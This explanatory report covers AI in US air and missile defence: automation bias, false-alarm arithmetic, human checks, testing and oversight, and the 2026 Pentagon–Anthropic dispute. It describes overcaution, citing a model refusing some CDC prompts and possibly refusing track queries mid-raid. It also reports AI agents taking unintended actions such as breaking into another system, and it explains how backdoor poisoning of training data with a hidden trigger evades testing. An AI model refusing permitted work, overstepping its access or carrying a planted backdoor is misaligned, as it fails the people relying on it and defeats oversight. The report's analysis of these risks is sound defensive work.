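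Investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). Task & Purpose quotes a finding that people elsewhere in the carrier's strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The group's staff first noticed a problem when their lawyer saw friendly symbols on the supposed missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

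U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. It leaves out the equipment faults, which also mattered. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group, so its crew had little practice in spotting when the shared picture was wrong. As with the Tornado, they treated a missing friendly signal as evidence of an enemy, when a broken radio could equally have explained it.

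### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people accept a machine's bad advice. Accident reports can't, because they leave out the cases where someone caught the error. The experiments usually test volunteers instead of air defence crews.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task close to air defence. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave a crew more trusting of AI than no course would, though a survey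 of the public cannot establish that for soldiers.

In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one from memory. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

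People can also fail to notice what a machine has left out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events it missed, compared with 59% for students who had it. The students with the aid apparently came to believe that they no longer needed to watch the gauges.

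In air defence, the equivalent is a missile that the system never shows as a threat. An operator's power to refuse a shot doesn't help then, because the system doesn't propose one. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud because a timing error had built up in its software over long hours of running. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the fault and had already written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

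There is less evidence from AI in actual use, and it is more disputed. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds considering each target from an AI-based system called Lavender before approving it. The Israeli military called the published figures baseless and said that the system only cross-referenced intelligence for human analysts. The Cove, which recounts the dispute, also cites the analyst Peter Layton's 2025 argument that working with AI encourages both automation bias and "action bias", a preference for acting over waiting.

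None of the experiments described here tested trained crews under attack. Training might make such crews more sceptical of the machine than the volunteers were, although it made the Patriot crews of 2003 less sceptical.

### Ten false alarms among 109

Even an accurate system can give a crew many false alarms if most of what it sees is friendly. Suppose that software examines 10,000 friendly tracks and 100 missiles. It wrongly labels 0.1% of the friendly tracks hostile and correctly detects 99% of the missiles. The crew then gets 10 false alarms and 99 real ones:

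10,000 × 0.001 = 10

100 × 0.99 = 99

10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9%

About one alarm in 11 is therefore triggered by a friendly aircraft, although the software mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. The two figures are easy to confuse. A contractor could truthfully advertise a 0.1% error rate to a general who wants to know what share of the proposed shots would be mistakes, which is about 9%.

An operator has good reason to stop checking such a system. It makes only 11 errors across 10,100 tracks, 10 false alarms and one missed missile, so an operator who accepted every label would be right 99.9% of the time. Accepting every alarm would be right for 99 of the 109 alarms. Investigating each alarm for 10 seconds would take about 18 minutes in total, mostly spent confirming what the screen already showed. If the checks delay shots, the operator's superiors will notice the delays long before they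 notice a prevented accident, because an accident that doesn't happen leaves nothing to see.

The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on how much friendly traffic there is:

| Friendly tracks | Missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

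The software is the same in every row. A crew that learned to use it under the first row's conditions would typically see 99 real alarms for each false one, and would reasonably come to trust it. If the Army then moved that crew to busy airspace with few missiles, nine out of 10 alarms would be false. The screen might not show that the odds had changed.

Something similar happened in 2003, when Patriot crews who had trained for missile attacks went to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile they engaged. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the area might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each unit had seen each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to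 produce two or three false alarms. This calculation is rough, since no unit saw every flight and the F/A-18 case began with a false track, not a misclassified aircraft. But it shows why testers can learn little about the risk in a real war from a few hundred aircraft.

The ratio of harmless aircraft to real threats would be even more lopsided for a shield over the United States, because many airliners fly there every day and an attack may never come. Ballistic missiles are easier to tell apart from airliners than cruise missiles or drones are, so a system looking for them should mistake fewer airliners for threats. But even if such mistakes are rare, every alarm on a day without an attack is false.

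### Whether a human veto reduces total errors

Defenders of automation reply that people make mistakes too, and that removing people from the decision could reduce the total number of mistakes. The Vincennes case supports this. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may support it too. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed press report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired all three missiles. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a CENTCOM statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).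 Officials have not published enough about either 2026 incident to show whether software contributed.

Having an operator check the alarms can do more good than harm, or the reverse. Suppose an operator checks the same 109 alarms and catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly refuses 2% of the real ones. This saves eight friendly aircraft and lets two extra missiles through. A more nervous operator who refuses 10% of the real alarms saves the same eight aircraft but lets 10 extra missiles through. Whether saving the aircraft justifies letting the missiles through depends on where the missiles were going and who was in the aircraft.

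In the airspace with 100,000 friendly tracks and 10 missiles, the same nervous operator saves 80 aircraft and lets one missile through. So a human check helps most when there is a lot of friendly traffic and few attackers, and least in a saturation attack, when the operator also has the least time. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but agrees that large ballistic missile raids clearly require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little could hold it back at the wrong moment.

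Better software could also eliminate more false alarms than the operator catches. Cutting the false-hostile rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the 10 false alarms to one, whereas the operator left two uncaught. If engineers can achieve that rate and it holds in combat, the case for a human veto becomes weaker.

Much then depends on whether the operator has information the software lacks. If both rely on the same radar track and the same missing IFF reply, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the operator may catch far fewer than 80% of the false alarms. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado were in roughly this position. A person with a phone line to air traffic control, a list of returning flights or a view from another radar can catch errors that the software can't detect. Removing that person would remove a useful check, even if they made more mistakes on average than the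 software.

### What helps people check

The simplest improvement is to show operators how sure the software is and why. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator in icy conditions with a computer adviser. Pilots who could see the adviser's changing confidence in its advice stalled less often and were more willing to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A single score helps less if the software can report high confidence when it is wrong. For air defence, the display should also show which evidence is missing. "No IFF reply" means little unless the crew can see whether their own equipment is working and has the right codes loaded. Both the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg lacked that information. Operators also need to know how old the data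 is, as some accounts of the Minab strike suggest.

After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that its IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. Crews still need a way to notice faults that the Navy has not yet found.

Another option is to make people think before they can agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people AI advice on a nutrition task. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked these designs least. Military users might dislike them too, and with stronger reason, since each forced check uses up seconds.

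The Cove proposes checks of this kind for AI-recommended strikes. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Above a set level of risk, a second officer would also have to approve. The article suggests that units try these checks but reports no tests of them. Such checks can fail. In 2003, commanders had added one by keeping launchers on standby, but the officer carrying it out did not know what the order would do. Plenty of people on the Gettysburg could have objected, so a second officer would help only if that officer had separate information and was willing to use it.

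There is some direct evidence that drills with planted errors help. In a small experiment reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though they still didn't check everything. Planted errors also let trainees practise catching mistakes that are rare in real use, since an instructor can make one alarm in five false even if the real figure is one in 1,000.

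The Army has tried something similar. Hawley reports that after 2003 it added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But the training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. As of 2017, the same sorts of mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews had probably learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 better than they had learned to doubt the machine in general, so instructors would need to keep inventing new errors for them to catch.

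Finally, commanders can set different defaults for different targets. Patriot could fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to decide and seldom resemble airliners, but wait for approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. Its record in 2003 supports this rule, since it successfully intercepted nine missiles but also shot down the Tornado, a friendly jet.

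On its own, however, the rule would not have prevented either shootdown, because a default based on the target's type depends on the software classifying the target correctly. The software had labelled the Tornado a missile, and the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. For automatic fire, commanders could also require a second radar to confirm the track, which might have exposed the false missile in the F/A-18 case. The British board wanted narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq had, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures would reduce the number of false alarms that reach the crew, so they would help even if nobody checked carefully.

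## What officials need to know about an AI component before relying on it

A crew can question only what appears on its screen. Before anyone relies on the system, other people have to find the faults that don't appear there, such as a retrained model that has become worse at recognising one kind of missile. To do that, they need a record of everything the system depends on.

The Defense Department increasingly depends on software that private companies did not originally design for military use, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. Military planners worry that an enemy could manipulate such software or corrupt its data, and that it could behave in ways nobody intended. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that the government needed better contracts because its usual ones suit fixed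 hardware rather than software that keeps changing.

### What a recommendation depends on

For Golden Dome's command network to be right in recommending a shot at track 14, at least seven things have to work:

| Part | How it can fail | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Jamming or a fault creates a false track or hides a real one | The radar crew, if a second sensor disagrees |
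| Data links | Tracks arrive late, twice or not at all | Network staff, and the battery's crew if the display shows the state of the link |
| Training data | It has wrong labels, planted examples or too few examples of a new missile | The team that assembled it, since users see only the resulting errors |
| Model | It gives a wrong label a high score | Testers beforehand, or investigators afterwards |
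| Host (the computers or cloud service running the model) | It stops, slows down or lets an intruder in | Administrators, quickly for a stoppage but perhaps not for an intruder |
| Updates | A new version changes some answers for the worse | The supplier, or testers who compare the versions |
| Operator display | It leaves out missing evidence or the age of the data | Operators, if they exercise with faulty equipment |

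Most of the people in the last column work outside the battery. Even a simple fault can go unnoticed, as the Gettysburg's broken IFF did. A bad model is harder to spot than a broken radio because it keeps producing output.

The map also has to trace each part back to its suppliers. If three of the nine companies building Golden Dome's command network used the same underlying model, a list of the companies would not show that. The map should record who can change, limit or withdraw each part.

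### Faults that leave the system running

Even a well-made model can encounter an object unlike any in its training data. Many models that classify objects divide a total score of 1 among a fixed set of labels. If the labels are "warhead", "decoy" and "airliner", the model has to assign one of them to a new kind of gliding missile, and it may give that label a high score. Testers may have found that 900 of every 1,000 tracks scoring 0.9 for "warhead" were warheads, but that result holds only for tracks like the ones they tested.

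Missile defence AI is unusually dependent on simulated data, because nobody has recordings of a large ICBM raid. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped to release, advises developers to prefer real data because generated data can introduce bias, but developers have little choice for the attacks that matter most to Golden Dome. A product that worked well in demonstrations can also fail under field conditions. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, write that autonomous drones from American start-ups made frequent errors in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming easily foiled them.

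An enemy can also create misleading conditions on purpose, most simply by changing what the sensors detect. For example, it could make a warhead tumble like a decoy. The enemy doesn't need access to the software to do this, though it helps to know how the software classifies objects.

An enemy with access to the training data could do more. For example, they could add a few hundred simulated warheads with a particular wobble, all labelled "decoy". A model trained on this data might recognise ordinary warheads correctly but ignore any with the wobble. NCSC New Zealand calls this backdoor poisoning, and distinguishes it from poisoning that makes a model worse in general or worse at one category. Testing should reveal general damage, but probably won't reveal a backdoor unless the testers happen to try the trigger, which in this case is the wobble.

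The guidance reports that hostile actors already poison AI training data, though its evidence isn't about weapons. Data from military radars should be harder for them to reach than the public text and images used to train general-purpose models. But Golden Dome is meant to combine military data with data from companies and allies, so the Pentagon will not control every source.

The usual protection against poisoned training data is a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It can prove that the data haven't changed since the supplier published them, but it cannot detect poisoned examples added before then. Developers can also train several models on different datasets and investigate when their answers differ. This costs more, and it fails if the same poisoned examples are in all the datasets.

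An update can introduce new mistakes even without enemy interference. Suppose testers run two versions of a model on the same 10,000 recorded tracks. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong, so the supplier can fairly call the new one better. But 50 of those 80 mistakes might be on tracks that the old version got right, and all 50 might involve one type of cruise missile. A crew that had learned when to doubt the old version would then doubt the new one in the wrong cases.

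The model's answers can also change without any change to the model itself, if a radar software update slightly alters the data it receives or an engineer moves the threshold for an alarm. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* noted in 2024 that the performance of closed models, whose makers keep the internal numbers private, had drifted over time. A customer who uses such a model through the supplier's servers has no model file to check, so they have to trust the supplier's version label or keep testing the answers.

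### When two checks share a weakness

The fourth kind of failure happens when several parts of a defence rely on the same component. Defenders often add a second check to catch what the first one misses, but it helps much less if both fail for the same reason. The following hypothetical figures illustrate this.

Suppose each of two checks misses 2% of threats. If the misses are independent, 0.04% of threats (0.02 × 0.02) get past both checks, or four in every 10,000.

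Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a missile type that was absent from the data used to train both. That cause alone makes both checks miss 0.2% of threats. The remaining misses, 1.8% for each check, are still independent, so the total is:

0.002 + 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.002324 ≈ 0.23%

About 23 threats in 10,000 now get past both checks, nearly six times as many as before, even though each check on its own still misses 2% of threats. Testers who measured the checks separately could not tell which pair was safer. They would have to run both checks on the same threats and count how often both failed.

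| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | Threats that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 50% | 101 |
| All | 200 |

Adding a third check helps little if it has the same weakness. If a tenth of the misses are common to all three checks, about 20 threats in 10,000 still get through, compared with 23 for two checks. Keeping two checks but cutting the common share from 10% to 5% would lower the number to about 14. Money for a third check might therefore be better spent on finding out what the first two have in common.

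Golden Dome is supposed to have several layers, so that interceptors near the ground can hit what the ones in orbit miss. The layers are somewhat independent because a sensor in orbit detects a hot engine, while a radar near the target detects a falling object. The programme would lose much of that benefit if one model labelled the object early in its flight and passed the label to the later layers. If the model mistook a warhead for a decoy, every layer would then repeat the mistake.

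There are still good reasons to use one model. Engineers have only one thing to test, a correction reaches every layer at once, and General Guetlein wants no seams between the systems. As a compromise, the network could share tracks while at least one layer identifies objects independently, using a model trained on different data. Buying from a second company would not guarantee different training data, because both companies might use the same government simulations or adapt the same commercial model.

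The illustration also assumes that threats arrive in a random mixture. An enemy that discovered the common weakness would try to build the whole raid from missiles that exploit it, rather than one in 500, and the average miss rate from testing would then be almost useless for predicting the result.

### Inventories, tests, logs and explanations

An inventory is the easiest way to find components that several systems share. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from the member countries' cyber agencies, published a list of what an inventory for an AI system should contain. The list includes the system's version, its last update and the outside services it exchanges data with. It also includes each model's producer, version, hash, known weaknesses and lineage, meaning the earlier models from which developers adapted it. If a widely used model turned out to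 have a backdoor, an official with such inventories could search for every system that uses it or a model adapted from it.

The G7 list is voluntary. If a supplier gives no version number, the inventory should record the version as unknown. An inventory lists what a system contains, but it can't show whether a model works.

American requirements for military systems are thinner, at least in public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the security of sensitive government networks, orders each agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems. The inventory only has to state the number of systems, so an agency could comply without listing any AI models. The military also keeps its AI inventories secret, according to Toh and Ayoub, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects as of 2023. This secrecy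 is understandable, since a list of components would help an enemy look for the weak one, but it means outsiders cannot tell how complete the inventories are.

To learn whether a model works, officials have to test it, preferably against a team that plays the enemy and changes its methods after each attempt. Such a team can find weaknesses that a fixed set of tests would miss. If the team finds none, the model may be sound, or the team may not have been skilled enough to find them.

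The lower the miss rate officials want to confirm, the more tests they need. If a system misses a share p of threats, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For testers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, that chance must be 5% or less, which takes about 3/p tests without a miss. Confirming a miss rate below 2% therefore takes about 150 tests, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Confirming the 0.04% rate of the two independent checks would take about 7,500. No government will launch that many target missiles, so most of the tests have to be simulated, and their results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If its designers misunderstood an enemy decoy, the model may pass every test and fail in use.

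After each update, officials must decide how many tests to repeat. Comparing the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks is fairly quick and shows exactly which answers changed. It catches new mistakes on familiar threats but not on unfamiliar ones. The Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new frontier models into use leaves little time for anything slower. Gaurang Dave, the chief technology officer of Marine Corps Systems Command, has warned that AI needs continuous monitoring after the military starts using it, according to MeriTalk. Monitoring works best when someone soon learns whether the AI was right. A missile shield may go years without a real attack, so monitoring would reveal plenty of false alarms but hardly any missed missiles.

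Logs help people find out afterwards why a system made a recommendation. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that ordinary logs record what happened but rarely which alternatives the software considered. It proposes a minimum of three records:

- what the system observed, and how confident it was
- the options available, and the score each received
- the version of the model in use at that moment

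For track 14, the first record would help an investigator tell whether the decision itself was bad or was based on bad data. The second would show whether "airliner" was a close second to "missile". The third, along with a saved copy of that model version, would let engineers rerun the track through the same model. Such records are routine in other fields, and the essay recommends requiring them in contracts because companies seldom build features that customers haven't requested.

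A log of the software's recommendations might have shown whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq. But such a log has no entry for a missile that the software never recognised. Engineers investigating a miss also need the raw sensor data, which take far more storage.

Explanations are the least dependable of these tools for a large learned model, because it has no written rule for an engineer to trace. Some systems have a second model write an explanation afterwards. The Space Review warns that this gives "a plausible account rather than a true one".

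Engineers can get more trustworthy evidence of what a recommendation depended on by changing one input and running the model again. If track 14's score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when they add a friendly IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, the recommendation depended on the missing reply, and the crew should check its own equipment before firing. This test doesn't show how the model will treat the next track. CSIS argued that access to a model's internal numbers often helps engineers diagnose failures, which is one advantage of open models for military buyers. Access allows more experiments but doesn't make the numbers easier to interpret.

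### Reliability figures and the White House's definitions

Officials could use these tools to publish reliability figures for military AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, even basic information about the effectiveness and safety of the Pentagon's systems is often hidden from Congress and the public. The published comparison for Maven covers staffing but not errors. Patriot's 2003 record is a poor guide to learned models because it is old and comes from a system that used hand-written rules.

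A performance figure is useful only with the conditions under which it was measured, because the same software can give few false alarms in quiet airspace and mostly false alarms in busy airspace. A buyer would need to know the software version, the alarm threshold, the mix of air traffic and whether anyone was trying to fool the system.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to have four qualities. The White House defines them in general terms:

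| Quality | Definition, in short | What it might mean for software that labels tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It recognises known missiles in the weather and traffic that the buyer specified |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | It still works under jamming or against a new type of missile |
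| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can make it more cautious about aircraft, and it becomes so |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Staff can spot wrong labels and correct or disconnect the software |

A system can be reliable without being robust. The Patriot software that mistook a Tornado for a missile, for example, may have applied its criteria exactly as written. Steerability is the hardest of the four properties to check, because it refers to internal behaviour and testers mostly see outputs. A model might become more cautious about every aircraft in the test set but not about others.

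None of the definitions includes a number. Under the memorandum, the "given conditions" for reliability could be a clear day with one target, and any "level of performance" could count as robust. The required level would have to come from elsewhere, such as the contract or the test plan.

The memorandum orders standard methods for testing. The defense secretary, acting through the head of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them to two White House officials. The methods must cover both the first approval and the upkeep of high-security AI systems. The White House may then publish them "where appropriate". None had appeared in public by early December, but they may be classified or still under review, so the agencies may have met the deadline.

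In October, NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system during a test. The practices should help a laboratory contain such an agent, but they give a missile defence programme no way to measure how often a model mislabels a track.

The agency also has a leading role in a voluntary government programme for testing companies' models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Tests of a general-purpose model could reveal security flaws before a contractor builds on it, but someone would still have to test the finished product with its own radars, links and crew.

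### The Pentagon's independent testers

The armed services do most of this testing, overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is independent of the programmes that buy the weapons, and the director decides how much retesting is done under Directive 3000.09.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites several sources who said he acted partly because the office planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome. In the order itself, Hegseth told the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law.

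A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

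The office's legal mandate also does not formally cover the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO asked Congress to consider explicitly including that route, and questioned whether the office had enough secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. Both issues could affect missile defence software, which the Pentagon wants quickly and keeps largely secret. Congress told the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

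In August 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation in a letter released by Warren's office (2026) and complained that the Pentagon had never provided an analysis to justify the staff cuts. Classified reports may still reach the officials who need them, but outside engineers can no longer use the public ones to check a contractor's claims.

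A separate Pentagon office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, is also short of staff. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

In another review, GAO recommended that weapons testing policies require repeated rounds of testing and continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Repeated testing suits software that changes every few weeks, but it takes more of the testers' time than a single trial before fielding. With a smaller test office, the Pentagon may have to rely more on results from the companies that sell the software. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data to check those results, because many of the systems are proprietary.

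## Who can restrict, change or switch off the AI

An AI supplier may keep some power over how the military uses its product. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about that power, first in public and then in court. Anthropic's terms included two limits on the use of its AI model Claude. The Pentagon objected to the limits and also feared that the company might change or disable Claude during a war. A company can have the right to forbid a use without having the technical means to prevent it.

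### What a supplier can still do on a military network

Suppose an air defence headquarters uses a general-purpose AI model to rank tracks. If the model runs on its maker's own servers, the maker can block a request, replace the model or cut off the customer. On a closed military network, the maker loses most of these powers or someone else takes them over. The right-hand column describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users:

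| Lever | On the maker's own servers | Claude Gov on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The maker can suspend a customer who breaks them | They still bind the customer, but Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or see the prompts |
| Refusals trained into the model | They affect every user | They remain, because they are part of the model |
| Live safeguards | Separate software can block a request | A monitor records risk scores, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
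| Hosting | The maker can cut off access | The Pentagon, a contractor or a cloud company runs the computers |
| Updates | The maker can replace the model when it likes | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before the Pentagon uses it |
| Withdrawal | The service stops | The installed copy should keep running, but the maker can stop supplying new ones |

Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a copy of a Claude Gov model once it has delivered that copy. Most details about Claude Gov come from her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she treated them as undisputed.

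Of the ways to restrict an AI, trained refusals are the most likely to surprise a crew. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A model that ranks tracks might likewise treat a question about a track as a request for help with killing, and decline to answer. This could happen during a raid without any action by the company. Testers can look for such refusals beforehand by giving the model realistic prompts.

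A supplier can influence the AI through updates, but only slowly. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, so it can't use an update to stop an operation already under way. But it decides how to train the next version, and the Pentagon would fall behind if it rejected every new version.

Even when the AI company has no part in hosting, a cloud company that runs the computers could stop the service, so officials need to check the cloud company's contract as well as the AI company's.

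### From two contract limits to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

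Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he took over the military's AI work that August and found the terms too restrictive. In the autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

Michael later described the talks on a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he had put missile defence scenarios to the company. In one, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael argued that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response in space would carry little risk. Another involved a swarm of drones. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically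 shot down drones attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Michael said Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then another for the swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, and he said he needed "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle."

His scenarios are among the easier cases for automatic fire because the targets are weapons and there is little time. They would be harder if the missile might be a peaceful space rocket or if a friendly drone was returning to the base. In the quoted remarks, he also doesn't explain which step of the interception chain Claude would perform. A language model could summarise the evidence about a track, but it is not an obvious choice for guiding an interceptor.

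Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons for the limits in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He presented the limits as based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its values and founding purpose.

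On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

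Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

The war with Iran began the following day. SecurityWeek reports that Claude was embedded in classified systems used in that war, and Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* described it as still in use there in April, when Anthropic lost an early court motion. At the time, the Pentagon was telling judges that Anthropic could not be trusted.

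### Where the two accounts conflict

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March gave the government's main written case for the designation. He and Anthropic disagree on several points of fact:

| Point | Michael's account | Anthropic's account | Evidence before the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval during operations | Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it "in real time" for an exception | It had never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner" | Michael's declaration about a meeting on 4 December 2025. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational restriction beyond its usage terms |
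| Claude's use in a sensitive operation | An executive questioned it, which raised doubts about whether the company would stop its software | The episode reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection | Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Press reports that Anthropic itself submitted said it had raised concerns with Palantir |
| Power over an installed model | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during fighting | It has no technical means of doing so | The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence in the California case |

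The first disagreement matters most for missile defence. A phone call to a company would take most or all of a 90-second window. But if Anthropic had granted an exception for hypersonic missiles in advance, as Michael said on the podcast, nobody would have needed to call during an attack. Both of his statements could be true if the company offered advance exceptions for the cases he described and phone calls for cases nobody had foreseen, but the published evidence does not show whether it did.

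According to press reports in the court record, the sensitive operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. When a supplier asks how a customer used its product, a commander could reasonably worry about what the company would do if it disliked the answer, even though the question is not necessarily a threat to withdraw the product.

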